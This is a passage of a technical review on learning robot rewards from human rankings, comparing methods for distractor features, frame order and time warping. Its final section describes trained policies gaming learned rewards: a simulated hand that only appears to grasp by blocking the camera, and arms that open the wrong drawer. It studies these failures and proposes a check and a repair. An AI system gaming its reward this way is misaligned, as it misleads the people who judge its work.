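The method depends on a sensible set of starting theories. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from a person's demonstrations. The person may show carefully how to avoid a stove but pay little attention to the distance from people. A robot that takes such demonstrations at face value will be confident about the features the person neglected, and it will spend its first questions correcting that mistake. Merker et al. therefore keep what the demonstrations taught about the well-covered features, treat the neglected ones as unknown, and assume that features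 unrelated to the task have weights near zero. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on when answering.

In simulation, this starting point beat standard active learning by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the starting point and the explanations each helped, and helped more together.

But Merker and colleagues give the robot a list of candidate features, such as its distance from the stove, whereas RAPL works from images and has no such list. In 2023, Tian and colleagues suggested active learning as a next step. One option would be to train several encoders on the same rankings and ask people to rank the triplets on which the encoders disagree most. *SENIOR* (2025) lists disagreement as an established way to choose queries for direct reward learning.

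A question is also useful only if the person can answer it. *SENIOR* selects pairs of clips in which the robot moves in clearly different ways, because people find these easier to compare. *SPEAR* (2026) similarly selects pairs that it predicts a vision-language model can tell apart. Its policies succeeded 88.9% of the time on average, 23.3 percentage points more than the best rival that used such a model, partly because it also improved how the robot explores.

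Questions that are easy for a user to answer can reveal little about that user's preferences. Two clips with very different motions are easy to compare, but they may differ in speed, path and grip, so the answer doesn't show which difference mattered. Two clips that differ only in where the gripper holds the bag would be more informative, if the user notices the difference.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, get more information from each comparison. People name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and say which of two videos is better on each. Separate answers record trade-offs that a single overall answer would hide, such as when one robot is faster and the other is gentler. One reward model learns from all the answers and takes the name of the quality as an input, so it can apply what it learns about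 "fast" to "speed", and vice versa.

Across four real tasks and two simulated ones, this method improved by 38 percentage points on methods that used a single overall preference or only success and failure. Judging four qualities instead of one can provide up to four bits per pair of videos without any extra robot time. It is more work for the person, who has to put each quality into words and judge it separately.

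## Do rankings remove distractor features?

An encoder tuned to one person's preferences should ignore what that person ignores. Tian and colleagues tested this with a harder version of the pushing task, which they call clutter. The table holds two rectangular blocks and four cubes, in red, green and the same blue as the goal region. The user wants the robot to push the two rectangular blocks to the goal together and leave the cubes alone, so the objects' shape matters but their color doesn't.

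The ground-truth reward applies the old pushing score to the rectangular blocks and subtracts a tenth of the distance each cube has moved. Moving one cube 50 cm therefore lowers the reward as much as widening the gap between the blocks by 5 cm. The task is also physically harder because the gripper can't push a rectangular block steadily, so the arm has to grasp one block and push the other with it.

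With 150 rankings, RAPL's policy succeeded about 65% of the time, roughly as often as a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. None of the policies trained on competing rewards succeeded much more than 10% of the time. RAPL's correlation with the ground truth was 0.61, compared with 0.59 on the simpler table. The correlation for direct reward learning fell from 0.38 to 0.26, and the correlations for the other encoders were between −0.17 and 0.11.

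RAPL clearly worked on a crowded table. Whether it learned to ignore color depends on how the colors varied in the ranked videos, which Tian and colleagues don't specify in either of their papers. In the preferred attempt they illustrate, the arm grasps a green block and uses it to push a red one.

If every object kept its color in all the videos, the rankings contained no information about color. In the earlier example with positions on a line, all the color differences would be zero, so training would not change w, the weight of color. The encoder could have used color to find the right blocks, and the policy would still have succeeded.

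If the colors changed at random, the result is more impressive, because the reward had to track the right blocks whatever their color. But neither measure would show whether the reward still depended on color. The policy received the objects' positions but not their colors, so it couldn't have learned to seek out red objects, and a bonus for red would only have added noise to its reward. The correlation compares frames within one video, where colors stay fixed, so a color bonus would be the same in every frame and wouldn't change their order.

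A more direct test, which Tian and colleagues do not report, would be to replay the same motions with the colors swapped and measure how much the reward changes.

### When the good videos share a color

Random colors are the easy case. The line example shows how strongly training can favor color when it goes along with success. The anchor is the expert's video. The preferred robot moves exactly like the expert and its object has the expert's color, so its transport cost is 0. The rejected robot stays idle, which costs 1, and its object's color differs by 3, which adds 3w. The model gives the person's answer a probability of

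P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 + 3w)))

P is 0.73 at w = 0 and 0.98 at w = 1. Training raises P, so it strengthens the distractor. More answers of the same kind would always strengthen it further, though by less as P approaches 1.

Now suppose one triplet breaks the pattern: the good attempt has the other color and the idle one has the expert's. At w = 1, the model gives this answer a probability of only 0.12. With standard maximum likelihood, that single answer pulls w down as hard as 49 of the others push it up. (With the sum of probabilities that the RAPL papers print, it would outweigh only about six.)

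As before, w must be below 1/3 for the reward to rank every pair correctly. How close training gets to that depends on the share of answers that break the pattern:

| Answers that break the pattern | Weight at which training settles | Ranks every pair correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps growing | No |
| 1 in 100 | 1.22 | No |
| 1 in 10 | 0.52 | No |
| 1 in 5 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 1 in 2 | 0 | Yes |

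Rare exceptions limit the damage but do not undo it. RAPL draws its triplets at random from a fixed collection of videos, so asking for more rankings leaves the share of exceptions roughly unchanged.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the same limit for reward models that score chatbot replies. No amount of data can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features of a reply, and separating the effects of strongly correlated features takes a great deal of data. They recommend deliberately varying such features during data collection. For a robot, that could mean repeating some good attempts with objects of another color, but someone first has to suspect that color is the problem.

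### What more comparisons did

Experiments by Tien and colleagues show how much a large number of comparisons helps. In their reaching task, the reward model received 13 numbers, eight of which had no effect on the true reward: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the joints' speeds and the target's coordinates. In the feeding task, 21 of the 40 inputs were distractors. To get attempts of varied quality, they replaced anywhere from none to all of a skilled policy's actions with random ones. They then compared every pair of attempts by the true reward, so 40 attempts gave 780 comparisons and 324 attempts gave 52,326.

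| Policy success with the learned reward | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a patient | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Using 67 times as many comparisons improved feeding a lot but hardly helped with reaching or scratching, although the reward models became more accurate on new comparisons in all three tasks. The larger collections probably included more attempts in which the spoon went behind the patient's head, which are the ones that distinguish signed from absolute distance.

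In a simulated running task, more data did largely correct the learned reward, which was wrong with 780 comparisons but roughly right with the two larger sets. The resulting policies still fell short. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was already one of the inputs.

They also tried adding comparisons of the behavior that the faulty reward had produced. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten attempts by the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original attempts, and continued training. These comparisons should expose the error because they include the behavior that exploits it. The policy still did badly, even though the reward model continued to predict comparisons accurately.

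To scratch, the robot has to touch the arm, move the contact point and limit its force, all at once. The policy failed at this even without the distractors, but it did far better when the reward model received an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched. Removing irrelevant features is therefore not enough if the relevant one is hard to compute. This is also a risk for RAPL, because it trains only the last layer.

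These success rates don't carry over to RAPL, because it compares images with expert videos and trains far less of its network. But RAPL's rankings can be ambiguous in the same way. If two explanations fit every ranking, which one is learned depends only on the training method's built-in biases, such as a bias toward simple features.

### Asking for the reason

People usually know why they chose a video, but a comparison records only the choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the reason too. In its example, a person wants a box with room for toys and always sees a large red box next to a small blue one. The choice could equally reflect a preference for size or color, so the person adds a short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box".

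Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the reason into an embedding ψ and the task instruction into an embedding θ. A trainable encoder turns the robot's recorded attempt into an embedding φ of the same length. The reward is the inner product φ·θ, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

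φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The two parts contribute r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ to the reward. Training requires r∥ alone to predict the person's choice through the Bradley-Terry model and penalizes the squared difference in r⊥ between the two attempts. Another term keeps r∥ from making up the whole reward. A looser version lets r⊥ differ between attempts, as long as r∥ differs more.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder currently stores size in the first number and color in the second. The attempt with the large red box has the embedding (2, 1) and a reward of 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. The attempt with the small blue box has the embedding (1, −1) and a reward of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The order is right, but 1.2 of the 2-point difference comes from color. If the colors are swapped, the large blue box gets 1.0 and the small red box gets 1.4, so the order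 is wrong. The penalty on r⊥ shrinks the color entries until the large box has the higher reward in either color.

The example assumes that the encoder already stores size along the reason's direction. The language model has learned from text alone, so ψ contains no information about what "large" looks like in an image. If the large box were red in every comparison, the encoder could store redness along ψ and satisfy every part of the training objective.

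In the experiments, mixing tasks helps separate size, the relevant feature, from color, the distractor. A simulated arm has to handle the larger of two cubes, which is always red when the task is to pick it up or pull it and always blue when the task is to place it or push it. All four tasks come with the same reason, "the cube is larger". Size explains the choices in every task, whereas red explains them in only two. The shared reason encourages the encoder to encode a feature that the tasks share.

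For the version with camera images, Hwang and colleagues trained on 500 comparisons per task and then swapped the colors. With the original colors, every method picked the right attempt at least 83% of the time. The table gives the accuracy after the swap:

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately, without reasons | 17% | 61% | 46% | 5% |
| Four tasks together, without reasons | 53% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
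| Four tasks together, with reasons as an extra prediction | 81% | 97% | 95% | 83% |
| Four tasks together, with ReCouPLe | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

An accuracy of 5% means that the reward chose the wrong cube almost every time, so it had learned to rely on color. Training on tasks with opposite colors raised the average from 32% to 71% without any reasons for the preferences, and ReCouPLe raised it to 98%. More than half of the improvement came from variety in the data. But when Hwang and colleagues used only two tasks, picking and pushing, variety did not improve picking, which stayed at 17%, while ReCouPLe reached 71%.

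The penalty on r⊥ also matters. Without it, average accuracy after the swap fell from 87% to 73% in a two-task version that used object measurements instead of images. In the same version, going from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task raised accuracy at picking from 57% to 69% without reasons, and from 73% to 91% with ReCouPLe. People wouldn't have to explain every choice. With 1,000 comparisons, accuracy was 82% when all of them had reasons and 78% when a quarter did.

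Hwang and colleagues also tested floor color, a distractor unrelated to the objects. In one pushing task, the floor was blue in the preferred attempts and gray in the rejected ones. In a similar task with a wall, the colors were reversed. After the colors were swapped, rewards trained on each task without reasons were right 23% and 11% of the time, while the looser version of ReCouPLe was right 79% and 90% of the time.

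Every color test used training tasks with opposite correlations, so the results don't show whether a reason would help with a single task in which color never varies. Software also wrote all the preferences and reasons. A real person may give a reason that sounds sensible but didn't decide the choice, or may not be able to give one at all. In 2023, Tian and colleagues suggested adding language to RAPL's rankings. RAPL's encoder would then have to learn to relate images to text, and 20 rankings would probably not be enough to teach it.

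### Separate questions and deliberate noise

Freeform Preference Learning replaces one overall comparison with a separate comparison for each quality. Torne and colleagues used it in a task where a robot had to put toast on a plate, and collected 1,477 answers from 295 pairs of videos, about five per pair. People used 41 different labels, and each answer took less time than a single overall comparison because they only had to watch the videos once.

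Asking about hygiene and placement separately can make a distractor less convincing as an explanation for people's preferences. Suppose one robot uses the spatula but drops the toast, while another places it neatly with its bare gripper. An overall preference credits everything in the winning video, including the lighting. With separate answers, the first robot wins on hygiene and the second on placement, so bright light in the first video can't explain both results.

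A distractor can still explain one of the rankings. If the hygienic attempts always happened in bright light, the reward model could learn to treat bright light as a sign of hygiene. Freeform Preference Learning has no penalty like ReCouPLe's to discourage this, but it starts from a vision-language model, which was trained on words paired with pictures and may already connect "hygiene" with the spatula. Torne and colleagues didn't swap a correlated distractor to test whether the reward model relies on it.

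Naming the qualities adds something beyond the number of answers, at least when the qualities conflict. In a simulated task, a robot had to put a nut quickly on the correct one of two pegs, but the fast demonstrations all used the wrong peg. The method achieved a throughput of 1.19, compared with 0.73 for overall preferences with the same number of answers. In a task about rearranging objects, the difference was small, with 84% success against 79%.

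Software can also break a correlation artificially. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, work with demonstrations and written instructions instead of rankings. A language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then adds random noise to each unmarked number in turn and penalizes any change in the reward:

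penalty = Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with noise in number j) − r(s)|

where s is the scene and m_j is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The reward learns to ignore a feature even if that feature never varied independently in the demonstrations. The method did up to 15% better than earlier ones that used language, with up to 4.7 times less data.

A similar penalty would suit RAPL well because it would require no more rankings. But an image has no separate number for color, so someone would have to recolor a block in the video without changing anything else, which is simple in a simulator and harder with real footage. Changing a distractor such as the arm's speed would require a new recording even in a simulator. The language model could also mark the wrong features as irrelevant, especially if the user's preference is unusual, and the penalty would then remove a feature the user cares about.

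### Objects that first appear after training

None of these methods covers an object that nobody anticipated. If a feature never varied in the ranked videos, training on the rankings leaves the weights on it in RAPL's last layer close to their random starting values. A new kettle on the counter may therefore change the embedding a lot or hardly at all.

An object that stays still and in view does limited harm because it shifts every frame's embedding by roughly the same amount, so good attempts still tend to score higher than bad ones. The risk is greater when the robot can change what the camera sees, for example by covering the kettle with its arm.

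One way to handle distractors is to edit the image before the network sees it. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for a robot that chooses between plans by predicting what its camera would see. The prediction network had trained in a toy kitchen where the robot moved a green pepper to a pan. When a new object (a cardboard box, a kettle or a pressure cooker) stood on the table, it warped or vanished from the predictions after a few frames, and sometimes the pepper vanished too.

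Chen and colleagues used this flaw to detect objects that the network predicts poorly. A vision-language model compares the first predicted frame with the fifth and lists the objects that have disappeared or become distorted. Other software paints those objects out of the original image, and the network predicts again from the edited image. The software then pastes the objects back into the predicted frames at the right depth, so that the frames show a collision if a plan would hit one of them.

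On a real robot arm, successes rose from two to seven in ten attempts, and collisions fell from four to one. With so few attempts, chance would produce a difference in success at least this large about 7% of the time. A more cautious system, which rejected predictions in unfamiliar scenes, also had one collision but never completed the task. The method handles only objects that stay still.

RAPL makes no predictions, so it would need another way to detect unfamiliar objects, perhaps by comparing each image with the videos that people ranked. Painting out an object would then give the encoder an image more like those it was tuned on. But the object would also stop affecting the reward, and a user who has just put a hot pressure cooker on the counter may want the robot to stay away from it. Chen and colleagues could paste the cooker back because a separate model checked each plan for collisions.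 RAPL has no such check, and its frozen encoder was never tuned on a ranking that involved a pressure cooker.

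## Does matching frames miss the order of events?

RAPL uses optimal transport to compare videos while it tunes the encoder, and again to compute the reward. Both times, the matching ignores when each frame occurred. In the earlier example with positions on a line, the expert visits 0, 1 and 2. A robot that visits 2, 1 and 0 produces the same three frames, so its transport cost is zero. If 0 is a closed drawer and 2 is an open one, the expert opens the drawer, and a robot that closes it still earns the highest possible reward.

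The problem remains even if the robot and the demonstrator start in the same state. In an example from *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, the demonstrator waits in state A and then moves to state B, giving the frames A, A, B. A robot that goes to B and comes back produces A, B, A. It also gets a perfect score, although it ends in A instead of B.

### Why a better encoder can't restore the order

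An encoder that embeds each frame separately gives an image the same embedding wherever it appears in the video. Shuffling the robot's frames therefore only reorders the rows of the cost matrix. Optimal transport weights all rows equally, so the original and shuffled videos have the same cost under any such encoder, however well it reflects what the person cares about.

Rankings can't correct this. Suppose two videos contain the same frames in different orders, and a person ranks them second and third. Both are equally far from the anchor, the best video, so the model assigns the person's ranking a probability of 0.5 regardless of the encoder, and training on it changes nothing. Training can even do harm if the worst video is a reordering of the best. The worst video's distance from the anchor is then always zero, so training can raise the ranking's probability only by moving the second-best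 video closer to the anchor, perhaps by erasing features that matter.

Sometimes earlier events leave a visible trace. A plate that the robot dried before stacking looks different from a wet one, and an encoder can capture the difference. Many tasks also constrain the order of events, since an object can't reach the goal without crossing the table. In the matchings that Tian and colleagues show, frames from preferred videos pair up with expert frames from about the same stage of the task, although the transport formula doesn't require this.

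### Preferences about order, speed and history

Some preferences depend on order, such as wanting the robot to pick up a stick before pushing a bottle with it. Others depend on speed. If a spoon moves between positions 0 and 1, a gentle stir might give the frames 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a frantic one 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Both stirs get the same score because optimal transport accounts for how long the spoon spends in each position, but not how often it moves between them.

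*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) adds that earlier events can affect a person's mood, and so how they judge later ones. "Non-Markovian" means that the reward at one moment depends on what came before. Ordinary direct reward learning misses such effects too, because it scores each frame separately and adds up the scores, which gives the same total in any order. *Preference Transformer* (2023) instead uses human comparisons to train a reward that depends on history and gives some moments more weight than others.

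Tian and colleagues' simulated users had no preferences about the order of events. Their ground-truth rewards depend on where the objects are at each moment, so shuffling a video's frames would leave the total reward unchanged. RAPL's success in those tasks therefore doesn't show whether it can capture order. On the real arm, the user wanted the fork placed gently, which depends partly on speed. RAPL had its lowest score there, though possibly by chance.

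### Time warping and stalling

Dynamic time warping, a technique from 1970s speech recognition, matches the frames of two sequences in order. The first frames must match each other, and so must the last. One frame can match several, which allows for differences in speed. For the reversed robot, 2 must now match 0 at the start and 0 must match 2 at the end, so the total distance rises from 0 to 4.

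But because many robot frames can match a single expert frame, the robot can wait at an expert frame without adding to the total distance. Suppose the expert's three frames are at 0, 1 and 2, and the robot has six frames. If the robot goes to 1 and stays there, only its last frame, which is matched to the expert's frame at 2, adds distance, and the total is 1. If it continues to 1.5 and gets stuck, four frames are each 0.5 away from the nearest expert frame, so the total is 2 and the robot gets a lower reward even though it got further.

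*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* shows a policy stalling in this way while learning to pull a lever. Stalling is a problem only if a policy trains on the cost. *BATCH* (2026) uses time warping to pair human and robot recordings before training starts, when the recordings are already fixed and can't be changed to lower the cost.

### A window that assumes equal pace

TemporalOT, the method from *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward*, keeps optimal transport but lets a robot frame match only expert frames from about the same time. With a window of one frame either way, the reversed robot's cost rises from 0 to 4/3. With a window of two, every match is allowed again and the cost returns to 0, so the choice of window matters. (The main formula as printed makes matches outside the window free, but the derivation in the appendix forbids them.)

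TemporalOT also averages the distance over three successive pairs of frames. Two frames that show an object in the same place then match well only if the object moves similarly afterward, so the comparison includes some information about direction and speed. Across nine simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, its policies had an average success rate of 61.1%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary optimal transport with the same discount factor. Removing either change made the results worse.

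The window works only if the robot and the expert move at a similar pace. Suppose the expert hesitates, and the frames are at 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. A robot that sets off immediately and stays at the goal at 2 visits 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and has a cost of at least 1. A robot that hesitates too and never gets past 1 visits 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and has a cost of only 1/6. Ordinary optimal transport also gives the failed attempt a lower cost, because it too requires the robot to spend as much time at each stage as the expert did.

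The researchers tested this by keeping only some of the demonstration's frames, which makes it look faster. In the basketball task, the success rate was 94% with the original demonstrations, 77% with every third frame and 44% with every fourth. Some of that drop may be because the shorter videos can leave out important moments.

### Rewarding ordered coverage

ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), the method from *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, treats every expert frame as a subgoal. It first measures how close the robot is to subgoal j at time t:

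P(t, j) = exp(−λ d(t, j))

where d is the distance between the two embeddings and λ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. P is 1 for a perfect match. ORCA then estimates how well the robot has covered the first j subgoals in order:

C(t, j) = max{C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)}

The first term preserves credit that the robot has already earned. The second multiplies its coverage of the earlier subgoals by its closeness to the current one, so reaching subgoal 3 brings little credit if the robot skipped subgoal 2. For the first subgoal, C is simply the closest the robot has come so far. With n subgoals, the reward is

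r(t) = C(t, n−1) × P(t, n)

The last factor depends on how close the robot currently is to the final subgoal, so the robot has to stay there. Coverage alone would remain high even if the robot reached the goal once and then left.

With λ = 1 and the expert at 0, 1 and 2, the rewards are:

| Robot's path | First frame | Second frame | Third frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.050 | 0.368 | 1.000 | 1.418 |
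| 2, 1, 0 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.235 |

A robot that has covered 0 and 1 no longer gains by stalling, because it receives a reward of 0.368 per frame if it stays at 1 and 0.607 per frame if it moves on to 1.5.

ORCA also has weaknesses. The policy will fail if the demonstration contains a subgoal the robot can't reach. The reward also favors finishing early, which doesn't suit a user who wants the job done slowly. And partial credit can lead to shortcuts. In the task with the stick and the bottle, the arm started near the stick, so it got some credit for the early subgoals without picking the stick up, and then went straight to the bottle. To avoid this, the researchers usually train the policy on TemporalOT's reward first and switch to ORCA halfway through.

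ORCA still needs a good encoder. In the earlier color example, optimal transport ranks the two robots correctly only if the weight of color, w, is below 1/3, and ORCA does so only if w is below 1/4.

### Tests with mistimed demonstrations

The researchers compared these rewards on ten Meta-World tasks in 2025, with one demonstration per task. They mistimed the demonstrations by keeping the first fifth at its original speed and making the rest five to ten times faster. The scores measure how long the robot remained successful, as a share of the expert's result.

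| Reward | Mistimed demonstrations | Well-timed demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ORCA without TemporalOT first | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 |

With well-timed demonstrations, most of ORCA's lead over optimal transport disappeared, and optimal transport did better on three of the ten tasks. Optimal transport ignored the overall order of events in both tests, yet it still scored 0.47 in this one. Uneven timing therefore probably explains more of the sharp drop in its score in the other test than ignoring the order does.

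This suggests that RAPL may have the same problem, but it doesn't test RAPL directly, because the encoder was an untuned ResNet-50. The optimal transport baseline also used TemporalOT's three-frame averaging, which RAPL doesn't use. In the main simulations, RAPL's expert videos came from the same collection as the ranked ones, so timing was probably less of a problem. Its reward also transferred to robots with different bodies, though Tian and colleagues didn't deliberately vary the pace.

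RAPL's encoder might in turn help ORCA. When ORCA's policies failed with other mistimed demonstrations, they often copied the arm's general motion but didn't align the gripper with the object. The researchers suspect that the distances between frames depended too much on the arm. RAPL trains its encoder on human rankings to correct this kind of fault.

### Combining a tuned encoder with an order-aware reward

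As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have combined an encoder tuned on human preferences with a reward that takes order into account. The ORCA experiments came close in four tasks where a simulated humanoid had to move its arms without falling over. General-purpose encoders gave rewards too noisy for training, so these experiments used a ResNet-50 tuned on 9,038 images to predict joint positions. With this encoder, ORCA on its own kept the humanoid in a successful pose for an average of 63 of 120 steps, compared with 15 for optimal transport. So the matching rule can matter a lot even when the encoder suits the task. But the demonstrations had only ten frames and unrealistic timing, which put optimal transport at a disadvantage.

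Zhang and colleagues trained the encoder on order when they adapted R3M, but they used no human preferences. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, reverse RAPL's approach by using ORCA to generate preferences instead of learning from them. Their system scores a robot's attempts against a few demonstrations, labels the clip with more progress as better, and tunes the policy on those labels. It uses R3M as the encoder and doesn't require anyone to rank videos.

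Labels based on ORCA's score raised policies from about 40% success to an average of 74.5% over five simulated tasks. Labels from time warping gave 61.7%, and labels from TemporalOT gave 42.2%. The 74.5% result used the change in ORCA's score from just before each clip to its end. Adding up ORCA's reward over the clip, which counts old progress again in every frame, gave only 46.7%.

The choice of encoder still made a large difference. When the arm had to put a square nut on a rod, it succeeded 72.0% of the time with R3M and 42.7% with SigLIP2, a general vision-language encoder. The original policy succeeded 39.3% of the time. Luu and colleagues also expect difficulty with tasks that require backtracking. *TimeRewarder*, which rewards progress through time, has similar difficulty with frequent back-and-forth motion.

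Replacing R3M with RAPL's tuned encoder in this system would directly test whether rankings and ordered coverage complement each other when the preference is about something visible in single frames, such as where the gripper holds a bag. If the preference is about order itself, the distance used to tune the encoder would also have to change, because under optimal transport RAPL cannot learn from rankings of videos that differ only in the order of their frames.

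Another option is to embed whole clips, so that motion and order can affect the embedding. Luu and colleagues' method that spreads a few human answers over many clips does this with a video encoder. But the reward model it then trains scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Even if the labels reflect the order of events, the reward can't depend on that order unless the robot's state or action at each moment shows what happened before.

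## What happens when a policy is optimized against the reward?

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People compared clips of its attempts, and the policy trained on a reward learned from their answers. The policy learned to move the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, attribute the problem to people seeing only one camera view. The OpenAI researchers solved it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

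The reward model may have predicted people's answers perfectly, since a fake grasp looked real to them too. But even when people can spot the fake, a test on recorded videos may miss the problem. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is a fake grasp, and that the reward model gives it the highest score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs of recorded videos include a fake, so the reward model can still order more than 99% of pairs correctly. But if we run the robot 1,000 times and keep the attempt with the highest score, we get a fake 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection repeatedly, and it also produces behavior that no recording contained.

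### When success and failure rise together

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy's true success rate can rise during training while the policy also learns to act on the wrong object, so watching the success rate alone may miss this problem.

The simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as opening the wrong drawer if the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. The initial diffusion policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

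Each training run consisted of 5,040 attempts. The reward came from one of the two general-purpose reward models, Robometer or RoboReward, or from the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Luo and colleagues then tested each policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
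| RoboReward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The recipe in the third row combines Robometer's progress score with the output of its success detector. In a related set of drawer attempts, that detector reported success in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes.

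The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, which ran the policies without further training. In 120 attempts per condition, the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement, so Robometer's training would have seemed to go well if judged by success rate alone.

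Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. On the initial policy's attempts, a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. That average mostly reflects the 352 of 424 failures in which the arm did not open the wrong drawer. Most of these attempts made little progress, and successes outscored them 91% of the time. In the other 72 failures the arm opened the wrong drawer, and successes outscored these only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

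To see what Robometer had learned, Luo and colleagues gave it the same kind of videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", all the scores were close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's scores therefore depended on whether the robot was opening a drawer, not on whether it was opening the right one.

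### Which behaviors become more common

Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If it maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved, the best policy satisfies

new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β means stronger optimization. When optimization is weak, a type of behavior becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace, even if successful attempts score higher.

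In the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. That puts the other failures at about 0.18. As a rough illustration, suppose that every attempt earns the average for its type and that β is 1:

| Outcome | Average reward | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17% | 23% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14% | 18% |
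| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 58% |

Training makes the two higher-scoring outcomes, successes and wrong-drawer failures, more common and other failures less common. Luo and colleagues saw the same shift when they trained a different initial policy five times and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Training turned 302 of the other failures into successes and 189 into wrong-drawer failures.

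They also applied the formula to the actual scores of the first policy's attempts. It predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2, while eight Robometer runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only model changes in how often existing behaviors occur, but training also creates new ones.

Under strong optimization, the highest-scoring attempts matter most. Luo and colleagues tested this with a policy that could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, each of which makes the diffusion policy move differently. In two runs that optimized Robometer's score especially hard, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, so in this case the success rate would have revealed the problem.

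A second task shows why it matters which attempts a behavior can replace. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between those two outcomes. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions.

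With a nearly red decoy in the favored position, decoy stacks received an average reward of 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase decoy stacks, which rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. When the cubes swapped places, the rule predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero. The rule also correctly predicted no increase in a third arrangement, which mixed blue decoys with nearly red ones.

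### A check before training, and a repair

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, engineers can apply it before training. They run the initial policy, sort its attempts by outcome and score them with the reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace, training on the reward is likely to make them more common. This check takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. On videos of the real arm, the initial policy's wrong-drawer failures averaged a reward of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all its attempts, so the check would have flagged the reward there too.

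However, this check can catch a failure only if someone thinks to look for that type of failure and the initial policy produces it. It would miss a fake grasp that the robot discovers only after thousands of attempts.

If the check finds a problem, the reward has to change. A wrong-drawer failure gets its score because the arm moves an object that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues therefore returned those objects to their starting positions, rendered the images again, and scored them with Robometer. If the arm had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed the arm moving in front of a drawer that stayed closed. The average score for wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

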